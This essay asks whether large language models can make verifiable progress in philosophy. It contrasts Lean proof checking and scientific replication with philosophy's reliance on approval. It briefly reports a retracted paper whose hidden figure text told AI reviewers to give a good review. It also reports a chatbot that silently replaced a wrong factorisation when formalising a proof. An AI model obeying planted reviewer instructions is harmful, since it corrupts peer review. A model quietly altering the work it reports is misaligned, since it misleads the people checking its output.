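# Whether large language models can make checkable progress in philosophy, and how to tell correct arguments from convincing ones

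## The question and the ideas it depends on

A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs now write both mathematical proofs and philosophical essays. A mathematician who doubts a model's proof can ask for it in a formal language and run it through a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Elegant or confident wording doesn't affect the result. No such program exists for philosophical essays. Someone has to read and judge each essay, and that judgment may depend on how well the essay is written.

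Verification here means a procedure that separates right answers from wrong ones without relying on how persuasive they seem. Mathematics has such a procedure for much of its output. Whether philosophy has one, or could get one, affects how far anyone should trust a model's philosophical work and whether that work could count as progress. Journals already face this question. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) lists AI-written articles in peer-reviewed journals, AI-written referee reports, and a flood of AI-generated submissions at some journals.

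### Valid, sound, correct and convincing arguments

An argument consists of a conclusion and the premises offered to support it. It is valid if the conclusion cannot be false when all the premises are true. Validity depends only on the link between premises and conclusion, so "All fish can fly; salmon are fish; so salmon can fly" is valid even though its first premise is false. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true.

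The argument that determinism rules out free will comes in better and worse versions. Determinism is the thesis that the distant past, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Suppose that Ann signs a contract this morning. A tempting version runs:

1. If determinism is true, then necessarily, if the past and the laws of nature are as they are, Ann signs.
2. The past and the laws are as they are.
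3. So if determinism is true, Ann signs necessarily, and therefore not freely.

This argument is invalid. In premise 1, "necessarily" applies to the whole "if ... then" statement, but in the conclusion it applies to the signing alone. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily", □(P → S) and P together entail S, but not □S. The mistake is easier to see in a more ordinary example. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. Suppose Tom is a bachelor. It does not follow that he could never have married.

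A more careful author can close the gap by arguing from what Ann has a choice about:

1. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail that Ann signs.
2. Ann has no choice about the distant past and the laws being as they are.
3. If someone has no choice about certain facts, and those facts entail that she does something, she has no choice about doing it.
4. Nobody acts freely who has no choice about the action.
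5. So if determinism is true, Ann does not sign freely.

The conclusion now follows, so the dispute is about the premises. Compatibilists, who hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true, often reply that Ann did have a choice in the ordinary sense, because she would have refused if she had wanted to. They must then reject premise 2 or premise 3, and they disagree about which. Other compatibilists instead reject premise 4, because they think a person can act freely without having had an alternative.

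There is also a much shorter route:

1. An action is free only if the past did not determine it.
2. If determinism is true, the past determined Ann's signing.
3. So if determinism is true, Ann does not sign freely.

This argument is also valid. If determinism does rule out freedom, both premises are true and the argument is sound. But it gives a compatibilist no reason to reconsider, because premise 1 is the disputed claim in general form. Philosophers call this begging the question. Given suitable formal versions of all three arguments, a proof assistant would reject the argument from necessity and accept the other two, including this one.

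So soundness is too weak a standard for a good argument. In another respect it is too strong, because many good arguments, such as those from analogy or from the best available explanation, are not valid and only make their conclusions likely. From here on, a correct argument is one whose premises are true, support the conclusion as strongly as claimed, and do not already assume it. A convincing argument raises its readers' confidence in the conclusion, whether or not it is correct. How convincing an argument is depends partly on its readers. When a phrase like "she had to sign" hides the necessity, the invalid argument about Ann can convince someone who would have caught the mistake about Tom immediately. The argument about choice may be correct even though it leaves many compatibilists unconvinced.

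### How a model learns, and where its reward comes from

Training starts with prediction. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The text shows which token actually came next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the quantity

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

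where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. In effect the model becomes less and less surprised by what people write. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or validity, so a fallacy that authors commit often enough is a perfectly good continuation.

Some AI systems work differently. *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* (Clay and Ontiveros, 2023) describes a toy "machine reasoning" program that stores two sentences. The first is that a physical duplicate of a person could lack consciousness. The second is that, if so, eliminative materialism (roughly, the view that beliefs and other everyday mental states do not exist) is false. The program applies a rule of logic and prints the conclusion that eliminative materialism is false. Whatever it prints follows validly from what its users enter, but it cannot check whether the two sentences are true.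 LLMs lack even the guarantee of validity. Koralus (2026) pointed out in a lecture at Oxford that the practice of building LLMs is not founded on logic or probability theory; the engineering came first, and studies of how it relates to probabilistic inference came later.

After prediction comes reward. The model writes answers, something assigns each answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For some tasks an automatic check can supply the number. A program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, runs the model's code against a set of tests, or passes a formal proof to a proof assistant. For other tasks the number comes from a judge's approval. People read pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers commonly fit a second model, a reward model, to those choices so that it can score answers in bulk. A standard way of doing this gives each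 answer a score $r$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

matches the judges' choices as closely as possible. If the judges prefer correct arguments, training will favour correct arguments. If they prefer fluent ones, training will favour fluency, and the scores alone will not reveal which of the two has happened.

Automatic checks can also be wrong, since code can pass weak tests without working and bad reasoning can produce a right answer. But a stricter test can expose these faults, whereas someone who doubts a judge's approval can usually only ask another judge.

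Philosophy has had no test for answers to its central questions except whether people approve of them. In a 2024 announcement of an essay competition, Cotton-Barratt described philosophy as the attempt to find answers by thinking "without the ability to observe answers". Nobody has an answer key for questions about free will, for example. A program could compare answers with the majority view in surveys, but that view is itself a record of approval. Some parts of a philosophical essay can be checked, such as whether a formalised step is valid or whether Kant wrote a given sentence, but these checks do not settle whether the essay's conclusion is true.

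People can easily mistake approval for quality. In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, Bloom asks readers to suppose that AI makes a paper better, and stipulates that the better version is the one experts prefer in a blind comparison. This definition is harmless in a thought experiment about research ethics. But using it as a target for training, or to test whether a model's philosophy is any good, assumes that experts prefer the correct argument.

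### From support tool to author

Clay and Ontiveros first made their case in a July 2021 guest post on Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession. One of them later wrote, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Two Cultures of Philosophy*, that AI tools could help philosophers do philosophy better whether or not the AI itself qualifies as a philosopher. Their 2023 paper sets the argument out in numbered premises. Good tools would make philosophers better at finding alternatives to their positions, finding relevant literature, detecting errors in their reasoning, having new thoughts, posing worthwhile questions and justifying claims. Philosophers who are better at these tasks are more likely to reach true views, or at least to get closer to them. Philosophy progresses when that happens across the field, so it would probably progress more with the tools. Clay and Ontiveros also claimed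 that useful tools were likely within a decade, and they concluded that philosophers ought to help build them. The tools they had in mind ranged from programs that recommend papers to simulated interlocutors and programs that reason over thousands of propositions. They claimed only a good chance that programs able to formalise arguments and reason with them would exist by 2100.

Clay and Ontiveros explain an "error" as, in large part, a feature of reasoning that leads to falsehood. It is therefore true almost by definition that a tool that detects errors will help its users towards the truth, which makes the claim less informative than it looks. The important question is whether a given tool really does detect errors, and they leave that to people. If a program reports that one proposition supports another, philosophers have to assess whether it does. Their proposal never needed an independent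 check on a machine's philosophy, because a human philosopher would assess the machine's output before drawing a conclusion.

The human role became less secure over the next few years. The 2024 competition, which Cotton-Barratt ran with the research group AI Impacts, asked how to automate wisdom and philosophy. It drew 90 entries, only one of which was obviously the work of an LLM alone, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Many people still expected LLMs to be assistants at most. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) reported that philosophers found the models of the time too neutral and too servile to be good thinking partners. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, one of the prize-winning entries, Noichl doubted that such models would produce interesting philosophy on their own, and instead used one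 to map the positions taken in 1,025 papers. By 2025 two philosophers at Illinois, Kevin Scharp and Benjamin Levinstein, were chaining more than 50 calls to AI systems, hoping to have a machine choose a topic, do the research and write a publishable paper unaided. They were "not there yet", according to Turner (2025) in *Deep Thinking in an Age of Artificial Thought*. In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by AI, according to Linacre (2026) in *Philosophically speaking*. Later that month it decided to accept no more, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. Noichl has since estimated that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance, though Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) notes that the figure varies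 with the detection software and the threshold. The estimate also does not show how much of the thinking the models did, because assistance can mean very little.

### Three questions that often run together

People who ask whether AI can do philosophy may be asking whether a model can produce good philosophy, whether anyone could tell if it had, or whether making that judgment could become routine. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next.

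In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that whatever gives humans philosophical knowledge could plausibly be reproduced in a machine. People know things they cannot directly verify, such as that the universe is not five minutes old, even though evolution never selected them for philosophical knowledge. The essay gives odds of about 60% that humanity could, at least in principle, create AI systems able to find the truth on important moral questions. Even if a model could write a correct argument about free will, people might not recognise it among a hundred fluent rivals.

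Bentham's Bulldog also thinks people could tell, because good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Many readers can see that the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good work, though few could match it. That seems right about skill, but Parfit's opponents also see his skill and still think he was wrong. Bentham's Bulldog grants that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers.

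Readers also rely on evidence from outside the text. The Daily Nous guest post *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that expert authorship is itself a reason to think a view worth considering, and that acceptance by a demanding journal is "evidence about evidence". When a model is the author, the first kind of evidence is missing, and the second is weaker if the referees have had models write their reports. Fluent prose does not make up for the loss. The philosopher Seth Lazar, quoted in Weinberg's *New* (2026), describes a world where AI systems "can one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", meaning they can produce one in a single attempt.

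Routinely telling correct arguments from convincing ones requires even more. Five specialists who argued over a paper for a year might well find out whether its main argument works. That would show that somebody can tell, but it wouldn't help an editor with a full inbox or a developer who needs scores for many thousands of answers. They need a check they can repeat with a reasonable amount of time and money, and they need to know how often it goes wrong. Cotton-Barratt's competition included a prompt about what a "science of philosophy" would look like that tested models on new questions "with ground truth held back". Ground truth is an answer already known by independent means, against which one can test a judge or a method. Such an experiment requires somebody to have the answers already and to have kept them out of the models' training text. Mathematicians and experimental scientists can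 supply many such answers, but nobody has them for free will.

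## How mathematics and experimental science check a result

Mathematicians check most proofs by reading them. A referee follows the argument line by line, fills in the steps the author skipped and reports what doesn't work. That requires a referee who knows the area, and sometimes there isn't one. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked people who formalise mathematics to check one of his proofs by computer, because nobody else knew the subject well enough. They needed half a year to establish that the proof was correct, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*.

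### A short proof and what Lean does with it

A formal proof starts with a statement in the proof assistant's own language. These lines state and prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
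```

The first line defines a natural number $n$ as even if there is some $k$ with $n = 2k$. The theorem states that if $m$ and $n$ are even (assumptions `hm` and `hn`), then $m + n$ is even. The proof comes after the word `by`. Since $m$ is even, there is a number $a$ with $m = 2a$, and Lean records this fact as `ha`. The next line does the same for $n$, with a number $b$. The last line gives $a + b$ as the number whose double is $m + n$. That leaves the equation $m + n = 2(a + b)$, which `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, derives from the recorded facts.

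Lean turns these instructions into one long expression that spells out every step, including the steps `omega` found. It then passes the expression to the kernel, a small program that contains only the basic rules of Lean's logic. In Lean a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the expression and accepts the theorem only if that type matches the statement. If the file had $a \times b$ in place of $a + b$, `omega` could not derive $m + n = 2ab$, and Lean would stop with an error on that line before the proof reached the kernel.

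A bug in Lean's `omega` tactic could stop it from finding a proof, but could not make a correct kernel accept a false theorem, because the kernel rechecks every proof `omega` produces. The kernel checks an LLM's proof in the same way, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model guessed the proof, copied it, or found it after a lot of bad reasoning.

Users have to trust the kernel, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Authors can also leave gaps on purpose by writing `sorry` in place of a proof, which Lean allows with a warning. They can declare extra axioms too, which Lean accepts without proof. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that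 the repository contained no `sorry` and concluded that every step was verified. The absence of `sorry` rules out placeholders, but a careful reader would also ask for the list of axioms and check what the theorems state.

In November 2026 Lean users ran the whole procedure on a far larger proof. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function takes the value zero, governs how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalised mathematics, certified it in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprinted. They had checked four things:

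- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it.
- The code proves that statement. Two separate programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it, working from an exported data file so that malicious code in the source could not interfere.

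Two of those checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took about three minutes and another about 28, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

### What the program leaves to people

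Suppose the author of the short proof about even numbers had swapped two letters and typed `k = 2 * n` in the first line. A number would then count as "even" if some number were its double, which is true of every number. The rest of the file would still compile unchanged, and so would a proof that 7 is even. Lean would report no error, although the file would no longer be about evenness.

Experts often make subtler versions of this mistake. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalised 50 theorems from one of the most demanding mathematics journals, reviewed the results by hand, and then had LLMs search them for errors. The LLMs found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations. In seven other cases the formalisation was faithful, but the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and the theorem as printed was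 false. Contributors to FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formalised statements, had merged 511 corrections by October 2026, though this isn't an error rate because some statements may have needed more than one correction. A famous statement that many specialists have inspected, like the Riemann hypothesis, is much less likely to contain a mistake than one that a single person wrote recently.

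A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to translate. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true theorem, that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the right factorisation without saying so and returned a correct proof. That proof compiled, but this did not show that the original argument was correct. The procedure rewards such changes because the model keeps revising until Lean accepts something, and no part of the test compares the result with the original text.

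Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a much more prominent case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time when the flow starts out smooth. The company published a written proof that they can, along with a Lean version. In one lemma the written proof bounds a function's derivatives up to order $m$ using another function's derivatives up to order $m + 4$. The closest Lean result needs derivatives up to order $m + 5$, so it is weaker, and it is proved by a different calculation. Elsewhere both a bound and the method of proving it differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan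 Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That claim concerns whether a single method could handle every possible text, so it doesn't rule out comparing a particular paper with a particular Lean file, and they compared two passages themselves. *Unit* (2026) proposes to make such comparisons easier by writing formal proofs so that each named lemma in the text has a counterpart of the same name in the code. Someone still has to make the comparison, because the kernel certifies the theorem but doesn't check whether the published reasoning is correct.

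Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who runs the list replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts.

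### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) counts 337 results on open problems, while most reports give OpenAI's own figure of 372 "families", each containing a main result with its variants and consequences. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and had not disclosed which ones the model failed to solve. Only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). Within about a week, roughly 42% of the main results had a formalisation (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026).

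OpenAI said that some results without a formalisation could contain issues and promised quick fixes, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to fixing an obsolete citation. These figures come from Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a round-up of recent corrections and retractions. The three withdrawn papers belonged to a group that had no Lean proofs.

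Independent confirmation has come slowly. Two of the manuscripts concern a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that in late October Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said he believed the more modest of the two was correct, while he and others were still checking its argument and sources. The work drew on Dunn's earlier techniques, so he was well placed to judge it but not entirely detached. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, lists several headline proofs that it did not check independently. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

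The blogger thezvi is more optimistic in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), arguing that plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so if there were many, people would have found more by now. This would be stronger evidence if the papers were easier to read, but many are barely readable, so few people are likely to find their errors. Weinberg quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who called what she saw "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", though she added that there was a lot to learn from it. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that another mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

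A result with a matching Lean statement and a clean list of axioms can be correct, and anyone with a computer can check it, even if the accompanying paper is badly written and convinces nobody. The Riemann proof is the extreme case. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Alpöge admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules date from a time when mathematicians had to understand a proof before they could accept it. They require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲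 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains.

Repeated checks by LLMs can also miss an error. Leading LLMs checked an early draft of an AI-assisted proof in twelve independent rounds and found no error. The proof was of a number theory conjecture that had been open for over 55 years. According to the *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OSVerify then found an error that affected three places, and it suggested fixes.

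### Predictions, measurements and replication

Experimental scientists, who have no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel, test a hypothesis by deriving a prediction from it, together with background assumptions about the instruments and materials, and measuring whether the prediction comes true. If it doesn't, the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false. If it does, the hypothesis has passed a test it could have failed. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a rival hypothesis might predict the same thing.

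Chance can also produce a success. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a positive result when there is no real effect. Suppose they test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their experiments detect 80% of the real effects. They will get 80 correct positives and, from the 900 false hypotheses, 45 mistaken ones, so 36% of their positive results are false even though the researchers made no mistakes. If other laboratories repeat all 125 experiments under the same conditions, about 64 of the true findings pass again, but only two or three of the false ones do. The false share drops to between 3% and 4%.

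The arithmetic holds only if the repetitions are independent and researchers report their failures. If the second laboratory uses the same faulty instrument, it will probably repeat the mistake. Researchers often don't report failures, so published results can be much less reliable than the 5% convention suggests. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to repeat 100 studies from leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong, since the second experiment may have been the faulty one, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance.

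Independent checking also requires access to data. A psychology journal recently retracted a paper on how using generative AI affects people's confidence at work because its author refused to share the data with the editors. The journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about a well-known study in which conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The study's authors had found inconsistencies in their dataset, and they say a reanalysis leaves the findings intact. Retraction Watch reported both cases.

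AI-assisted discoveries go through the same kinds of test, but these tests don't show how much the AI contributed. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. A laboratory can test whether the enzymes work as claimed, but the result will be the same whoever had the idea. Establishing whether Claude discovered anything takes dated notebooks and a record of what people told the model. The Navier–Stokes announcement led to a similar dispute, which a proof assistant can't settle. According to Information Age, Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. A working enzyme or a verified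 theorem is therefore weaker evidence of a model's abilities than it may seem, unless outsiders know what the model started from.

Even the answer keys that researchers use to test models can be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with stored answers, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to measure what models can do. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of the set's hardest tier, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These errors occurred even though specialists wrote the problems and mathematics has the best checks of any discipline. An error in the key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Still, Epoch could find and fix the errors because a mathematical answer is a definite claim that somebody else can work out again.

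### Can a machine's proof justify a theorem?

Some philosophers of mathematics think that these successes leave out something important. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that a proof generated by an LLM can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. In outline, the argument runs:

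1. Mathematical justification requires more than a high probability that the theorem is true.
2. However well an LLM has performed so far, nobody can be confident that it has settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians, so its proofs do not give that justification on their own.
3. Human checking cannot supply it, because an LLM's proof is harder to check than a human's.
4. Translation into a formal language and checking by computer cannot supply it either.
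5. So LLM-generated proofs never give properly mathematical justification.

The evidence for premise 1 comes from mathematicians' practice. The Miller–Rabin test can show that a large number is prime with an arbitrarily small risk of error, perhaps smaller than the risk of a slip in an ordinary long proof, but mathematicians don't count a positive result as a proof. Most of them do accept the proof of the four colour theorem, for which a computer checked more than a thousand cases, and the classification of finite simple groups, whose thousands of pages no single person can survey. They evidently require something besides reliability. Tanswell and Berg consider several proposals for what this is, including that a rational person could grasp and verify the proof as a whole, or that an expert could become convinced just by considering each step. They concede that the accepted proofs cause trouble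 for these proposals, so premise 1 rests on a standard that nobody has stated precisely.

Premise 2 adapts a puzzle about rule-following that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers all fit addition, but they also fit an invented rule that matches addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so we cannot tell from her answers which rule she follows. Similarly, a model that has used "prime" or "continuous" correctly a million times might misuse it in the next case. But Kripke's puzzle was about people, so if it undermines trust in LLMs, it also undermines trust in mathematicians. A defender of the premise needs a relevant difference between the two, such as the shared training and constant mutual correction of human mathematicians.

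What readers say about OpenAI's manuscripts has given Premise 3 some support since the article appeared. But a manuscript that is harder to check is not necessarily impossible to check. A mathematician who spends a year on one of those manuscripts and follows every step seems fully justified in accepting its result.

The argument is weakest at premise 4. If a model uses a deviant concept of "prime" in a formal proof, either the steps still follow from Lean's definitions and the deviance does no harm, or they don't and the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel's check doesn't depend on the model's concepts, which matter only when a model writes the statement or claims that a formal proof expresses a given text. Bastounis and colleagues' findings show that this worry is real for written arguments. In the Riemann case, though, the statement came from Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. The kernel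 or hardware could still be faulty, the kind of doubt that philosophers raised about the four colour theorem decades ago. Researchers can reduce this doubt by running other checkers on other machines.

Only the argument's point about understanding holds up. Nobody can yet explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true, as a good proof would, and someone who thinks mathematical justification requires such understanding can reasonably say that it is missing. Verification requires less, and kernel checking provides verification even if every premise in the argument is true.

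### What makes these checks work

Proof checking and experiment have little in common on the surface, but where they work they share four features, and each can fail separately.

The standard is fixed in advance. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis existed before Alpöge's proof, so he could not adjust it to suit what Claude had found. For the same reason, some experimenters publicly register their predictions before they collect data. OpenAI's release meets this condition for individual problems that others had already posed, but not as a measure of the model's general ability. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company chose which results to publish after seeing how the model had done.

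The check is independent of the author, since a kernel gives the same result for a proof whoever submits it. Reviewers are easier to influence, and LLM reviewers can be especially easy. Retraction Watch describes a paper with a figure that told any AI reviewer to give a good review, in tiny letters hidden by matching the colour of the graph. The publisher has since retracted the paper.

When a step fails in Lean, the file doesn't compile and the error message gives the line. In ordinary mathematical writing, a wrong sign looks much like a right one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a set of test problems for checking research papers, notes that models doing this task tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, because both can come down to a couple of symbols. An error in a formal statement also produces no error message, which is why so many of them survived human review in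 the *Annals* project.

Checking a result usually takes less time than discovering it, though until recently this was doubtful for formal proof. Even in 2025 a specialist could spend days or weeks formalising a single page of a textbook, according to Spektrum. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that, according to OpenAI, its model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks on a proof that one checker accepted in three minutes. Manuscripts without a formalisation, however, now take longer to check than to produce. The average result in OpenAI's October release took about three hours of computing, and mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the papers contain.

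## What would count as progress in philosophy

Mathematicians can recognise the proof of an open conjecture as progress without first defining progress, but philosophers seldom have examples that clear. In *Thinking about Progress*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton complain that optimists and pessimists about philosophical progress rarely say what they are measuring, so optimists celebrate achievements that pessimists never denied, and pessimists list failures that optimists accept. They borrow four definitions from the debate about scientific progress. A field might progress by accepting theories that capture more of the truth, by reducing the number of unsolved problems, by gaining knowledge, or by gaining understanding.

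They don't argue for any of the four, but the choice affects what counts as progress. People who have never thought about it may suppose that knowledge is true belief. Many philosophers used to say that it is justified true belief, which is probably also false but seems closer to the truth. Moving from the first theory to the second was progress if progress means getting nearer the truth, but not if it means gaining knowledge, since nobody can know something false.

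Dellsén and colleagues also separate what progress is from how anyone could recognise it. A correct definition of progress may still be useless for checking whether progress has been made. So for each measure, it matters whether a competent person who doesn't already hold the view at issue could apply it.

### Convergence on the truth

In 2004 Peter van Inwagen observed that philosophers agree about almost nothing, and that when they do agree, it is usually that some theory is wrong. Physicists also disagree at the edge of research, but they have a large body of settled theory. The cutting edge of philosophy, he wrote, is "pretty much the whole of it". Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, restated this complaint as a more exact thesis.

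His measure is collective convergence to the truth, meaning that agreement on the right answers to the big questions grows over time. The big questions are those that philosophers counted as big at the start of the period, so a question doesn't drop out once people have settled it. For the degree of agreement he suggests a variant of Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the disagreement found between pairs of respondents and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Convergence counts as large only if it matches that of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period. The argument then has two premises:

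1. There has not been large collective convergence on the big questions of philosophy.
2. If there has not been large collective convergence on those questions, there has not been large collective convergence to the truth on them.
3. So philosophers' answers to the big questions have not shown large collective convergence to the truth.

Premise 2 is not trivially true, because "large" means "as large as in the sciences". If scientists had converged on falsehoods while philosophers moved slowly towards the truth, premise 1 could be true and the conclusion false. Chalmers finds the premise plausible because agreement among scientists is at least as likely to be agreement on the truth. Most past scientific theories turned out to be false in detail, but he suggests asking coarse questions with only a few possible answers, on which scientists' record looks much better.

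For premise 1 he relies mainly on the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which put thirty questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments. About 47% replied. The table gives seven of the results; the remaining respondents chose other answers or none.

| Question | Most popular answer | Next most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world? | Yes, and people can know about it: 82% | Scepticism: 5% |
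| Is there a god? | No: 73% | Yes: 15% |
| Is there knowledge independent of experience? | Yes: 71% | No: 18% |
| Is there free will? | Yes, even under determinism: 59% | Yes, but only without determinism: 14% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 57% | No: 27% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes: 56% | No: 28% |
| What makes acts right? | Duties and rights: 26% | Consequences: 24% |

On 23 of the thirty questions in the first survey, in 2009, the leading answer had less than 60% support. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, gives three results from a second survey in 2020. Of those who expressed an opinion, 79% accepted realism about the external world and 72% accepted that there is knowledge independent of experience. The distinction between statements true by meaning and statements true because of the facts was accepted by 62%, compared with 65% in 2009.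 About 1,700 people answered each of these questions, compared with roughly 900 in the first survey, so differences of one to three points probably mean nothing.

Nobody ran such a survey in 1909, so Chalmers also compares two old lists of problems. Of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900, the eighth of which includes the Riemann hypothesis, about ten had clear solutions by the time Chalmers wrote, and seven more had partial ones. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) had led to general agreement. The comparison somewhat favors mathematics, because Hilbert set a research agenda, while Russell introduced beginners to old puzzles. But the gap has grown since then.

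Chalmers attributes the difference to how easily opponents can reject a premise. Few scientists can reject a well-replicated observation, and few mathematicians can reject an axiom, but philosophers can usually reject a premise and accept the consequences. Compatibilists, for example, deny that if we have no choice about the past, we have no choice about what it entails. Arguments then lead to what Chalmers calls sophisticated disagreement, in which each side learns what else its view commits it to but keeps the view.

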